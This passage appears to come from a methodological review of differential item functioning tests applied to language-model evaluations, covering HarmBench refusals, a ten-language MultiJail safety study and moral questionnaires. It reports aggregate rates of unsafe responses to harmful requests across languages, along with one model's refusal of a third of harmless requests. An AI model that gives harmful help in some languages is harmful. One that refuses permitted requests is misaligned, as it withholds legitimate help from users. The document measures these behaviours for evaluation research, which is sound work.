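The 0.5 is a correction for small counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here *p* is about 0.02.

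### Moderate or large?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam organisation, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 to get a value called delta. In the example, delta is −2.34, with a standard error of about 0.95. The negative value means that the rewording made "acceptable" a less likely answer. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) sets out the ETS rules. The US government's national school assessment, NAEP, also uses them, according to its document *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

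| ETS class | Size of delta | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1, or any size if not significant | Not significantly different from 0 |
| B, moderate | Everything else | |
| C, large | At least 1.5 | Significantly greater than 1 |

The example's shift counts as moderate under the ETS rules. Its delta, 2.34 in size, is significantly different from 0 and big enough for class C (large). But class C also requires a size significantly greater than 1, and 2.34 is only 1.42 standard errors above 1 (*p* is about 0.08). With the same percentages and just over 160 configurations, the shift would count as large.

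The label therefore depends partly on how many respondents a study has. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples. If the true shift were equal to the one in the example, researchers using 120 configurations would class it as large only about 40% of the time. Researchers should report delta with its standard error, and readers should not take "moderate" to mean that a shift is known to be modest.

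### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF completely. If the rewording had produced 12 "acceptable" answers in every band, the least permissive configurations would have become more lenient and the most permissive ones stricter, and the item would no longer distinguish between them. But these changes would cancel, so the common odds ratio would be exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. For each item, the researcher fits

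$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1S+\beta_2G+\beta_3SG$$

where *S* is the matching score and *G* is 0 for the original and 1 for the rewording. The researcher tests *β*₃ first. If it differs from zero, the effect of the rewording depends on permissiveness, and the DIF is non-uniform. If it doesn't, the researcher drops that term and tests *β*₂ for uniform DIF.

In the original example, with the band as the score, *β*₂ is about −1 and *β*₃ is close to zero, so the shift is uniform. If the rewording instead produces 12 "acceptable" answers in every band, *β*₃ is about −0.9. Even a change that large would narrowly miss significance with 120 configurations (*p* ≈ 0.06), because interactions take more data to detect than overall shifts.

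A common effect size for this method is how much *R*², a measure of how well the regression predicts the answers, increases when the researcher adds the terms involving the wording. *A general framework and an R package* (Magis, Béland and colleagues, 2010) lists two scales for this increase and a version of the ETS scale based only on size. In the example, applying the four available rules to the same data produces three different labels.

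| Rule | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| ETS, with significance tests | −2.34 | Moderate |
| ETS cutoffs, size only | −2.34 | Large |
| *R*² increase, cutoffs of 0.13 and 0.26 | 0.06 | Negligible |
| *R*² increase, cutoffs of 0.035 and 0.07 | 0.06 | Moderate |

Moral ratings from 1 to 7 require a version of these methods for ordered responses. Collapsing the ratings into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" discards information, and the result can depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, model the probability of a rating at or below each point on the scale, and let an item's location and slope differ between groups. Their method also infers the groups from the answers. That could be useful when a rewording affects only some language models, though researchers would need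 to check the inferred groups against outside information.

### Lord's chi-square

Lord's method compares the item curves themselves:

1. Fit the same IRT model separately to each wording.
2. Put the two sets of estimates on a common scale.
3. Divide the squared difference in an item's parameters by its sampling variance.

With the one-parameter model, the statistic is

$$Q_i=\frac{(b_{i,R}-b_{i,O})^2}{SE_{i,R}^2+SE_{i,O}^2}$$

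With the two-parameter model, the test uses the differences in *a* and *b* together, along with their covariances, so it can also detect non-uniform DIF.

Suppose an item's location is 0.5 in the original and 1.5 in the rewording, with a standard error of 0.3 each. *Q* is 1/0.18 = 5.6, which is significant. But each separate fit sets its own zero. If the items the researcher assumes did not shift have locations 0.4 higher in the rewording, the two zeros are 0.4 apart. Subtracting 0.4 leaves a shift of 0.6 and lowers *Q* to 2.0, which is not significant, so the conclusion depends on which items the researcher assumes did not shift.

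Under the one-parameter model, the methods measure the same thing on different scales. Henninger and colleagues explain that the size of delta is 2.35 times the difference in location, so a delta of −2.34 corresponds to a shift of about one logit.

### When the same models answer both wordings

All three tests, as described so far, treat the two sets of answers as independent. Suppose instead that 60 configurations each answer both wordings and that, as before, 36 answer "acceptable" to the original and 23 to the rewording. The relevant evidence is then how many configurations switched answers.

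If 13 configurations switched from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and none switched back, the evidence of a shift is very strong, because switches that were equally likely in both directions would be this one-sided only about once in 4,000 samples. If 20 switched one way and 7 switched back, that would happen about once in 50 samples, which is roughly as strong as the evidence from two separate halves. This comparison is McNemar's test, which is the Mantel-Haenszel method with each configuration as its own band.

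Comparing a configuration with itself removes its stable peculiarities, but the rewording may still change its latent standing. If a rewording made a model stricter about everything, the model would switch on many items, and each switch would look like DIF. The researcher therefore has to compare the switches on one item with those on anchor items. A regression can do this by giving each configuration a separate latent standing under each wording and estimating an additional shift for each item. The ETS cutoffs don't apply because they were not designed for a ratio of switches, which is 20/7 ≈ 2.9 in one case above and infinite in the other.

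### Anchors and purification

In Lord's method, the anchor items set the common scale. The Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression have no named anchors, but Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that the matching score plays the same role. If several items in the score have shifted, configurations in the same score band may not be equally permissive.

Wallin and Huang illustrate the danger with five items. Three have not shifted, and the other two have shifted by 0.6 and 0.8 logits.

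| Anchor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Latent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

If the researcher uses item 5 as the only anchor, the three sound items appear to have shifted, the item with the biggest shift looks stable, and the group's latent average seems to have risen. As in the hot-car example, both explanations fit the answers equally well.

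Purification is the usual way to look for better anchors. The researcher tests every item using all the items as anchors, removes the flagged items from the anchor set, and tests every item again. The process repeats until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Magis and colleagues warn that this may never happen, because the procedure can cycle between different sets of flagged items. Software therefore usually limits the number of rounds.

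The procedure is circular, because the current anchors determine which items look shifted, and those results determine the next anchors. A stable set is consistent with itself but may still contain shifted items. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), stepwise selection can also end at a different set if it starts from different anchors. Purification still often helps. Zwick found that it improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction, can reduce detection when shifts in both directions balance out, and is advisable when the pattern is unknown. A harsher key word is likely to push many items the same way, so purification should help unless the word has shifted most of the questionnaire.

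Other methods, like alignment, assume that few items have shifted. One chooses the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In the five-item example, this correctly puts zero at the middle value. But if the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the middle value would be 0.6, and the two items that hadn't shifted would appear to have shifted by −0.6. Under the Rasch model, researchers can also compare pairs of items without choosing anchors, as *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains. If the gap between two items' locations changes, at least one of them has shifted, but the comparison can't show which.

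Choosing anchors from the same data used for testing also makes the later *p*-values too small, because ordinary tests assume the anchors were fixed in advance. A simple remedy is to choose anchors using half of the model families and test the remaining items on the other half.

Researchers studying paraphrases can avoid much of the problem by giving every model a core set of items in identical words and rewording only the others. The core items are then sound anchors, as long as each item starts a new conversation. This works less well for a translation of the whole questionnaire. If models really are stricter in Korean, their answers to core items in English won't reflect that, and the difference will look like DIF in the Korean items.

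### Correcting for many tests

With 30 sound items and a 5% significance level, a researcher should expect 1.5 false flags. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 79%. There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 items, each needs a *p*-value below 0.0017.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/30. It then flags that item and every item ranked above it.
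- **A simulated maximum** repeats the whole analysis on data generated without DIF, records the largest statistic each time, and flags only items that exceed 95% of those maxima.

The dilemma in the example has a *p*-value of 0.022. If it were one of 30 tested items, Bonferroni would not flag it, and Benjamini-Hochberg would flag it only if it also flagged at least 13 others. A researcher who had singled out this dilemma in advance would not need either correction.

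Bonferroni and the simulated maximum are suited to claiming that a particular item has shifted, because they limit the chance of even one false flag. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing items to rewrite, where a few false alarms do little harm. An item that is never flagged may still be a poor anchor, because a small study may have missed its shift.

### HarmBench: comparing developers

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues used these methods to examine whether refusals measure one thing, and whether they do so equally across different developers' models. They started with four datasets of harmful requests in HELM Safety. Models passed 92 to 94% of the requests in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse, so they used only HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%. They dropped two of its requests and analysed the remaining 398 across 81 models.

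They compared item response theory (IRT) models by hiding a fifth of the responses and predicting them from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the hidden responses.

| IRT model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unlabelled dimensions | 0.282 to 0.287 |
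| Three dimensions: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions: HarmBench's subject areas | 0.255 |

The fair comparison is with 0.322. The two-parameter model with one dimension did worse than the simpler one-parameter model, which scored 0.330, probably because of a fitting problem. Going from the best one-dimensional model to a three-dimensional one raised the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%. Models with three and seven dimensions predict almost equally well, so the number of dimensions is uncertain, but one is too few.

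Copyright explains part of this, because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends on what it memorised as well as on whether it refuses. Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved prediction, but by less (0.278 compared with 0.293). The direct and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, so models that refuse one kind of request usually refuse the other too.

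Stewart and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, which had similar pass rates (87% and 89%). They matched models in three bands of estimated refusal ability, used the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, and set the cutoff from the maximum statistic in 5,000 simulations without DIF. When they matched models on a single score, they flagged 13 items. When they matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item remained flagged. With logistic regression, the number of flagged items fell similarly, from 17 to 2.

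A comparison of closed and open models produced no flags at this cutoff, although their pass rates were far apart, at 78% and 51%.

### Two readings of the drop

One explanation is that the single score mixed different behaviours. Suppose developer A's models refuse 95% of copyright requests and 75% of contextual ones, while developer B's refuse 75% and 95%. HarmBench has about 100 items of each type, so both developers' models have about the same total across the two types. When researchers match models on that total, A's refuse copyright items more often and B's refuse contextual items more often, so many items seem to show DIF. When researchers match on the copyright score alone, they compare models that are equally strict about copyright, and the apparent DIF disappears. Wallin and Huang show mathematically that matching on one score when several dimensions matter can produce apparent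 DIF even if every item works identically in both groups.

The other explanation is that matching on the narrower scores hid a real difference between developers. Perhaps developer A trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests. That training would raise their copyright score, and matching on that score would remove the training's effect from the comparison. The lack of flags would then not show that the two developers' models behave alike.

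The same invented percentages fit both explanations, so the responses can't show whether strictness about copyright is a separate trait or a departure from a general tendency to refuse. Stewart and colleagues say the drop is consistent with aggregation but doesn't rule out real differences in particular areas.

The fall from 13 to 1 also overstates the change. With a looser cutoff that each sound item would exceed 5% of the time, the single score gave 94 flags. Matching within item types gave 50 (27, 16 and 7), while about 20 would be expected by chance. Some of the excess may come from models that share a developer's training methods, since the simulations treated models as independent. The groups were also too small for Stewart and colleagues to try purifying anchors, as an even split would put only about seven OpenAI models and four Anthropic models in each band.

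A rewording can create the same ambiguity. Suppose a paraphrase makes models stricter only about contextual requests. If researchers match models on a single overall score, many contextual items will look faulty, but if they match on a score for contextual items, the same change will look like a shift in the models. Researchers should report the results from both scores.

### Translated tests with right answers

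In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard show how common item shifts can be in exam-style questions. They gave 102 language models the MGSM maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a selection of MMLU questions in seven. They fitted the one-parameter model separately in each language and chose as anchors the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items against English, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. This is similar to Lord's method, except that the anchors came from the same data.

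On average, 48.3% of the tested maths items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items shifted significantly. The average absolute shift was 1.14 logits in maths and 1.50 in MMLU. Both are larger than the one-logit shift in the invented dilemma, although estimation error inflates averages of absolute shifts.

These percentages leave out the anchors, which were the most stable quarter of the items. In maths, 63 of the 250 problems were anchors. If no anchors shifted, about 36% of all the maths problems did, and about 24% of all the MMLU items. Swahili raises the MMLU average considerably, since 69% of its tested items shifted, compared with 21 to 27% in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese.

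Items can keep the same order of difficulty and still show DIF. Science items kept their order across languages better than other MMLU items, yet science and technology subjects had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%, while the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. One possible reason is that when items' difficulties are widely spaced, they can shift a lot without changing the order.

Discriminations were less stable than difficulties. In maths, the rank correlation of discriminations averaged about 0.10 between two languages, compared with 0.61 between random halves of the models within one language. Noisy estimates therefore can't explain most of the disagreement between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard found no items with stable discriminations to use as anchors, so they tested only difficulties for DIF. All their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may show fewer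 shifts.

These rates don't apply directly to moral or safety questions, though item shifts also appeared in a statistical model of refusals in many languages.

### Why a value item is harder to check

When a maths problem becomes harder for models after translation, a bilingual checker can solve both versions. If the answer is 42 in English but 36 in Telugu, the translation is wrong. If both answers are 42, the checker can look for an unfamiliar word or an ambiguous sentence. The right answer gives the checker a reference independent of the models' responses. It also makes the shift easy to interpret, since fewer correct answers means worse performance. Anchors are still needed, because the models may simply be worse at Telugu.

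A value item has no correct answer. In the invented example, 60% of configurations call the act acceptable under the original wording and 38% under the rewording, and neither percentage is the correct one. The direction of the shift also depends on labelling, because a researcher could just as well score "unacceptable" as 1, which would make the item easier instead of harder. DIF methods can show that the dilemma moved by about one logit relative to the anchors, but not which wording better captures the models' views. Refusals are a partial exception, since experts can check whether a translated request is still dangerous.

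Deleting every flagged value item is a poor default because it could remove the dilemmas about one moral concern and leave a questionnaire that passes the invariance tests but measures something narrower. Researchers should first have people compare the item's two versions again, then write more versions. If the original and nine paraphrases have locations near 0.5 and a tenth paraphrase is at 1.5, the tenth is probably worded unusually. Researchers who have only two versions should report the results for each.

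## A worked case: safety refusals in ten languages

When a model gives unsafe answers to dangerous requests more often in one language than in another, the model may be weaker in that language, or particular requests may work differently once translated. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study designed to tell these explanations apart.

### Design and scoring

The items were the 315 requests in MultiJail, each in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The respondents were 61 configurations of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small or fast versions that newer ones have replaced. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million responses.

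GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 (detailed harmful help) to 5 (clear refusal). Most scores were 1 or 5, so the researchers reduced them to safe or unsafe. Two people then scored 300 responses, 30 per language, and agreed with GPT-5.2's safe/unsafe labels 93% and 97% of the time. After correction for chance, one person's agreement with GPT-5.2 was 1 (perfect) in Swahili but only 0.56 in Chinese. Thirty responses per language are too few to show whether GPT-5.2 is equally strict in every language.

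The failure rates also depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescored GPT-4o-mini's responses, it rated 9.7% of them unsafe, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.2.

### Why one answer per request is too few

Larsen simulated smaller tests by drawing answers at random from 20 that Llama 3.1 8B had given to each harmful request. One answer matched the most common label among the 20 for 92.5% of requests, three answers for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. With the temperature fixed at 0, a single answer matched the most common of five labels 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Repeats are more useful at the temperatures Zhang and colleagues used, which ranged from 0.4 to 1.3.

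Matching the most common label is also a lenient standard because it ignores rare failures. If a model responds unsafely to a request one time in ten, a single sampled answer will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a set of ten will miss it 35% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar results on three or fewer samples per prompt could have clearly different failure rates when sampled 20 to 100 times.

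Estimating a shift requires comparing failure rates. If the configurations answer a request safely 90% of the time, a failure rate based on one answer from each of the 61 configurations has a sampling error of up to 4 percentage points. Ten answers from each reduce the error to about 1 point.

### The equation

For configuration *j*, request *i* and language *L*, the probability of a safe response is

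$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j+\delta_{jL}-\beta_i-\gamma_L-\tau_{iL})}}$$

- *θ* is the configuration's robustness, its general tendency to respond safely.
- *δ* is the model-by-language deviation: how much more or less robust the configuration is in this language.
- *β* is the request's hardness. Models respond safely to a hard request less often.
- *γ* is the language's overall difficulty, which applies to every request and configuration.
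- *τ* (tau) is the request's shift in this language, the DIF term. A positive shift makes safe responses less likely than the other terms predict.
- *α* is the request's discrimination, which is the same in every language.

English is the reference language, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero there. Strictly speaking, *θ* is therefore a configuration's robustness in English, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as independent of language.

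The table works through an invented request with a discrimination of 2.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, *θ* | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Deviation, *δ* | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hardness, *β* | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Language difficulty, *γ* | 0 | −0.3 |
| Shift, *τ* | 0 | 0.8 |
| *θ* + *δ* − *β* − *γ* − *τ* | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Multiplied by *α* | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a safe response | 86% | 60% |

Without the shift, the Swahili probability would be 88%, slightly higher than in English. But a deviation of −1.0 with no shift would also give 60%, so we need answers to other requests and from other configurations to distinguish the two explanations.

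### The anchors and the prior

As in other DIF tests, the answers alone can't separate a language's overall difficulty from its shifts, so the researchers needed anchors.

Zhang and colleagues first tried purification. When they considered only requests with enough variation in the answers, it left no anchors, because a request could be stable in some languages and shift in others. When they dropped that restriction, the anchors covered so narrow a range of hardness that the estimates of *γ* and *τ* were almost inseparable. They therefore devised their own rule based on Lord's chi-square, used it to choose 40 comparatively stable requests, and held the shifts of those requests close to zero.

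For the other 275 requests, they used a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it pulls small shifts almost to zero but barely changes large ones. Like the alignment method, it favours a few large shifts over many small ones.

The estimates only partly fit that assumption. The median absolute shift was 0.46. For a request with the average discrimination of 2.72, a positive shift of that size lowers a 90% chance of a safe response to 72%. Shifts of this size seem common, which makes it harder to find 40 stable requests.

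### One dimension, and what it measures

Configurations that responded safely in one category of harm tended to do so in the other 17, and factor analysis found one dominant dimension. This supports giving each configuration a single robustness score on this benchmark, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed at least two dimensions for a broader set of safety tests.

The single dimension could be general caution rather than an ability to recognise danger, since the researchers did not pair the requests with harmless ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), for example, GPT-OSS-20B responded unsafely to under 1% of harmful requests, but it also refused 32% of similar-looking harmless ones in one of the two test sets. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

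Zhang and colleagues also infer that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism, but a pattern in scores across models can't establish this. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless English requests. They then checked how much of that difference also appeared in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. In 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, less than 10% did. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. They did not analyse the models' responses, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

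### Many models were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although researchers often expect safety to be worst in languages with little training data. Across all Grok configurations, 22% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12% in Bengali. Excluding responses in which Grok had failed to understand the language changed its failure rates by less than 1 percentage point, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap.

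Different settings of the same model gave nearly identical robustness estimates, so the result from the 16 base models alone is more informative. Six of the 16 were least safe in English. Even if they were an independent random sample, the share of all such models that are least safe in English could be anywhere from about 18% to 61%.

All 16 models were closed, but Neuwinger and colleagues found differences in both directions among open models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to 200 English requests and to their translations into up to 59 other languages.

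| Model | English original | Translated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |

The translated versions also varied the wording, so the differences are not due to language alone. Still, English results can't predict even the direction of the change.

### How many requests shifted

Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of requests that were harder in each language than in English after allowing for that language's overall difficulty. The share was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. These percentages are based on point estimates, without a significance test for each request.

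They probably understate how many requests a typical model handles less safely than in English, because they leave out the model-by-language deviations. These deviations averaged −0.26, so part of the general effect of language ended up in *δ* instead of *γ*. In the invented example, a Swahili shift of 0.2 would not count, because it is smaller than the 0.3 by which Swahili is easier overall. But the deviation of −0.2 would still make this configuration less safe on that request in Swahili than in English.

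The study also found that the largest shifts tended to involve physical crimes, above all theft. One theft request accounts for much of this pattern, producing 7 of the 15 largest shifts, each in a different language. Among the 100 largest shifts, the average for theft was 4.0, but without this request it would be about 2.1, close to the figure for discrimination. When a request shifts in nearly every translation, the English version may be the unusual one, perhaps because a slang term makes the danger more obvious.

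### Mistranslation

If poor translation caused most shifts, worse translations should show larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues rated every translation with four automated measures. These ratings had a correlation of about −0.10 with the shifts, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variance in the shifts. Native speakers also rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and the correlation between their ratings and the shifts was close to zero.

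Severe mistranslations can still have a large effect on individual requests. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, and these had an average shift of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of the 50 largest shifts in these languages came from severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one Bengali request, for example, "drugs" had become "medicine". But severe mistranslations affect only 4% of the requests, so they can't explain much of the overall variance.

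The 1% figure is less certain for two reasons. The automated measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, with correlations of 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali, and noisy measures tend to make any relationship look weaker. Also, no native speakers rated the Javanese and Swahili translations, although those languages had the most shifted requests.

### Cultural mismatch

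Even an accurate translation can seem less threatening if it refers to something unfamiliar, such as an American identity number. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as MultiJail inherit their harm categories from the English source. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on a multilingual testing exercise, found that equivalence would be hard to achieve even if every prompt were rewritten from scratch.

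Zhang and colleagues asked the native speakers about 30 requests with perfect translation ratings and very large shifts. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them. In five of the 12, the request also came across differently, for example as less specific or less threatening.

This is weak evidence that culture caused the shifts, because the native speakers did not judge a comparison group. If 40% of the well-translated requests with small shifts also contained American references, the 12 cases would be unremarkable. A better test would have native speakers judge a mix of requests with large and small shifts, without telling them which was which. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible cause rather than a confirmed one.

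Another approach is to compare translated requests with culturally adapted ones. In Neuwinger and colleagues' larger set of languages, adapted requests had a lower average failure rate than translated ones for seven of eight models. But only some requests could be adapted, so the two averages cover different requests. A fair comparison would use only the requests that exist in both forms.

### How firm the estimates are

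The estimated shifts are precise. Shift estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.995 for robustness estimates. But both halves use the same translations and the same judge, so this check can't reveal errors in the translations or the judging.

The list of the largest shifts depends on the reference language. The researchers refitted the model with each of the nine other languages as the reference, and the overlap between the resulting lists of the 100 largest shifts averaged 0.38. Overlap is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on either, so 0.38 means that two lists shared about 55 entries. Some loss is unavoidable because shifts in the reference language are zero by definition. The finding about English depended less on the reference language, with 19 to 22 configurations still least safe in English.

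The anchors are a weaker part of the analysis because many were not truly stable, though they were more stable than the other candidates. In a second test using logistic regression, anchors showed non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. This result also casts doubt on using one discrimination per request across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* adds to that doubt, as it found that discrimination was the least consistent item property across languages.

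Zhang and colleagues also tested their anchor rule on simulated data in which half the requests had shifted. When the shifts resembled those in the real data, 27% of the anchors the rule chose were shifted requests. When the shifts were all in the same direction, 60% were, which is worse than choosing at random.

The judge's verdicts may also depend on language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated the same English answers into five languages and asked six models to judge them. For requests about violence and other overt harms, each judge's verdicts on whether an answer was a refusal were consistent across languages, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 to 0.99. Verdicts on whether the answer was safe were less consistent, with agreement of 0.37 to 0.80.

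In Zhang and colleagues' data, three judges disagreed on 18% of the responses involving the 100 largest shifts, compared with 10% of the rest, although across all shifts disagreement rose only slightly with size. The judges disagreed most often in Javanese, so judging errors may have inflated its shifts. Researchers should have native speakers read the responses behind the largest shifts before drawing conclusions from them.

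Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts responses that were not used to fit it. The table gives the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen safe response as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the same probability for a simpler method that uses only the average safe rate for each request in each language.

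| Left out of the fitting | Full model | Model without shifts | Simple table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the data | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One developer's models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The shifts clearly improve predictions for random gaps in the data, but they can't help with a new language, because nobody has estimated its shifts yet. The simple table has no information about a new language either, so it is easy to beat there. The comparison did not include a fairer baseline, such as each request's average safe rate in the other languages.

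For a new developer's models, the simple table predicts failures better than the full model does. The full model has no data to estimate the new models' robustness, while results from other developers' models still show which requests are hard in each language. In this case, the full model is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

### What the raw failure rate would have hidden

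Some models were least safe in English, which a failure rate pooled across languages would have hidden. Separate rates for each language would have shown this without item response theory, but they would still have hidden most of the shifts. About 59% of the shifts made safe responses less likely and 41% made them more likely, so many cancelled out in each language's average.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the configurations by pooled failure rate and by estimated robustness, and 43% of them moved by at least ten places between the two rankings. Robustness here refers to English and the pooled rate covers ten languages, so this doesn't show that the pooled ranking was wrong. Within any single language, the two methods gave very similar rankings.

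Using the raw rate would also have penalized the models for unsafe responses to the six severe mistranslations. All six were in Bengali or Chinese, and the translation needed fixing first.

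## Moral and value questionnaires across languages

Moral questionnaires have no right answers to check a translation against, so the best available baseline is how well the same questionnaires work among people.

### How well the questionnaires work among people

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a poor record across countries. In 2012, students in 27 countries answered its 20-item short form. In each of the first nine countries analysed, the expected five-factor model estimated at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible and suggests that the answers did not separate into five distinct concerns. When researchers pooled those nine countries, only 10 of the 20 items had their highest loading on the intended foundation. A rearranged model gave valid estimates in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine.

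*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports a better result for the short form in 30 societies. The data supported the five factors, but loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) cultures and the rest. The result may be better partly because comparing two broad groups is easier than fitting the model country by country, with only 139 to 411 students in each country.

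Invariance can also fail between groups who answer in the same language. When researchers tested each foundation separately among US college students, loadings were equal for Black and white students but intercepts were not. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch version of the short form to 1,496 students. The five-factor model did not fit, and even metric invariance failed between men and women.

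In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced the second version of the questionnaire, which has 36 items on six foundations. They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 populations, partly with the alignment method. That method supports approximate comparisons of averages, a weaker result than scalar invariance.

The short form of Schwartz's questionnaire in the European Social Survey has done better in invariance tests. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites the 2008 analysis, which found metric invariance across countries, and a 2011 analysis with a similar result. But the 2008 analysis found scalar invariance only within subsets of countries.

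These results suggest that when a model fails an invariance test across languages, the questionnaire may be at fault. For instance, Americans and Iranians differ in intercepts on the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and a model trained on English and Farsi texts may reproduce that difference. Even then, it would be wrong to interpret a difference between the model's average scores in the two languages as a difference in moral concern.

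### Averages on moral questionnaires

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models in eight languages. The models are old, but the design is still common. Each model answered the official translation in each language 100 times, and Aksoy compared raw averages for each foundation. Language, model and their interaction had highly significant effects on all six foundations.

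The significance tests treated the repeats as independent observations. They show that each model's answers differ reliably between these particular texts, but results from four models are weak evidence about models in general.

Aksoy also classed English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD languages, and Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese as non-WEIRD. Scores range from 1 to 5, and the table shows how much higher each model scored in the WEIRD languages, based on the published averages.

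| Foundation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.63 | +0.37 | +0.45 | +0.84 |
| Equality | −0.08 | −0.48 | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Proportionality | +0.92 | +0.04 | +0.45 | +0.60 |
| Loyalty | +0.57 | +0.07 | +0.69 | +0.47 |
| Authority | +0.34 | −0.22 | +0.68 | +0.27 |
| Purity | +0.32 | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Average | +0.45 | +0.01 | +0.45 | +0.44 |

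GPT-4o-mini's purity entry is uncertain, because the published averages and test statistic point in opposite directions.

Three of the four models gave ratings about 0.45 points higher in the first group of languages. All the items are forward-keyed, so a stronger tendency to choose high numbers in those languages would raise the scores for every foundation. Llama and Mistral showed this pattern, which Aksoy interprets as favouritism towards WEIRD languages, but response bias could explain much of it.

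Subtracting each model's average difference changes the result for equality. In the raw scores, two models rated equality higher in the first group and two rated it lower. After the subtraction, all four rated it lower in the first group relative to the other foundations, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. As with Schwartz's scales, the adjusted scores can support a claim about priorities but not about levels.

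The instructions may have added to the bias. They told models to avoid words such as "cannot" and to write no negative sentences about the subject, which a model could take as a reason to agree. This instruction may also be stronger in some translations than in others. Gross mistranslation of the items is unlikely because the translations are official, but individual items may still have shifted in meaning. The models may also really express different priorities in different languages.

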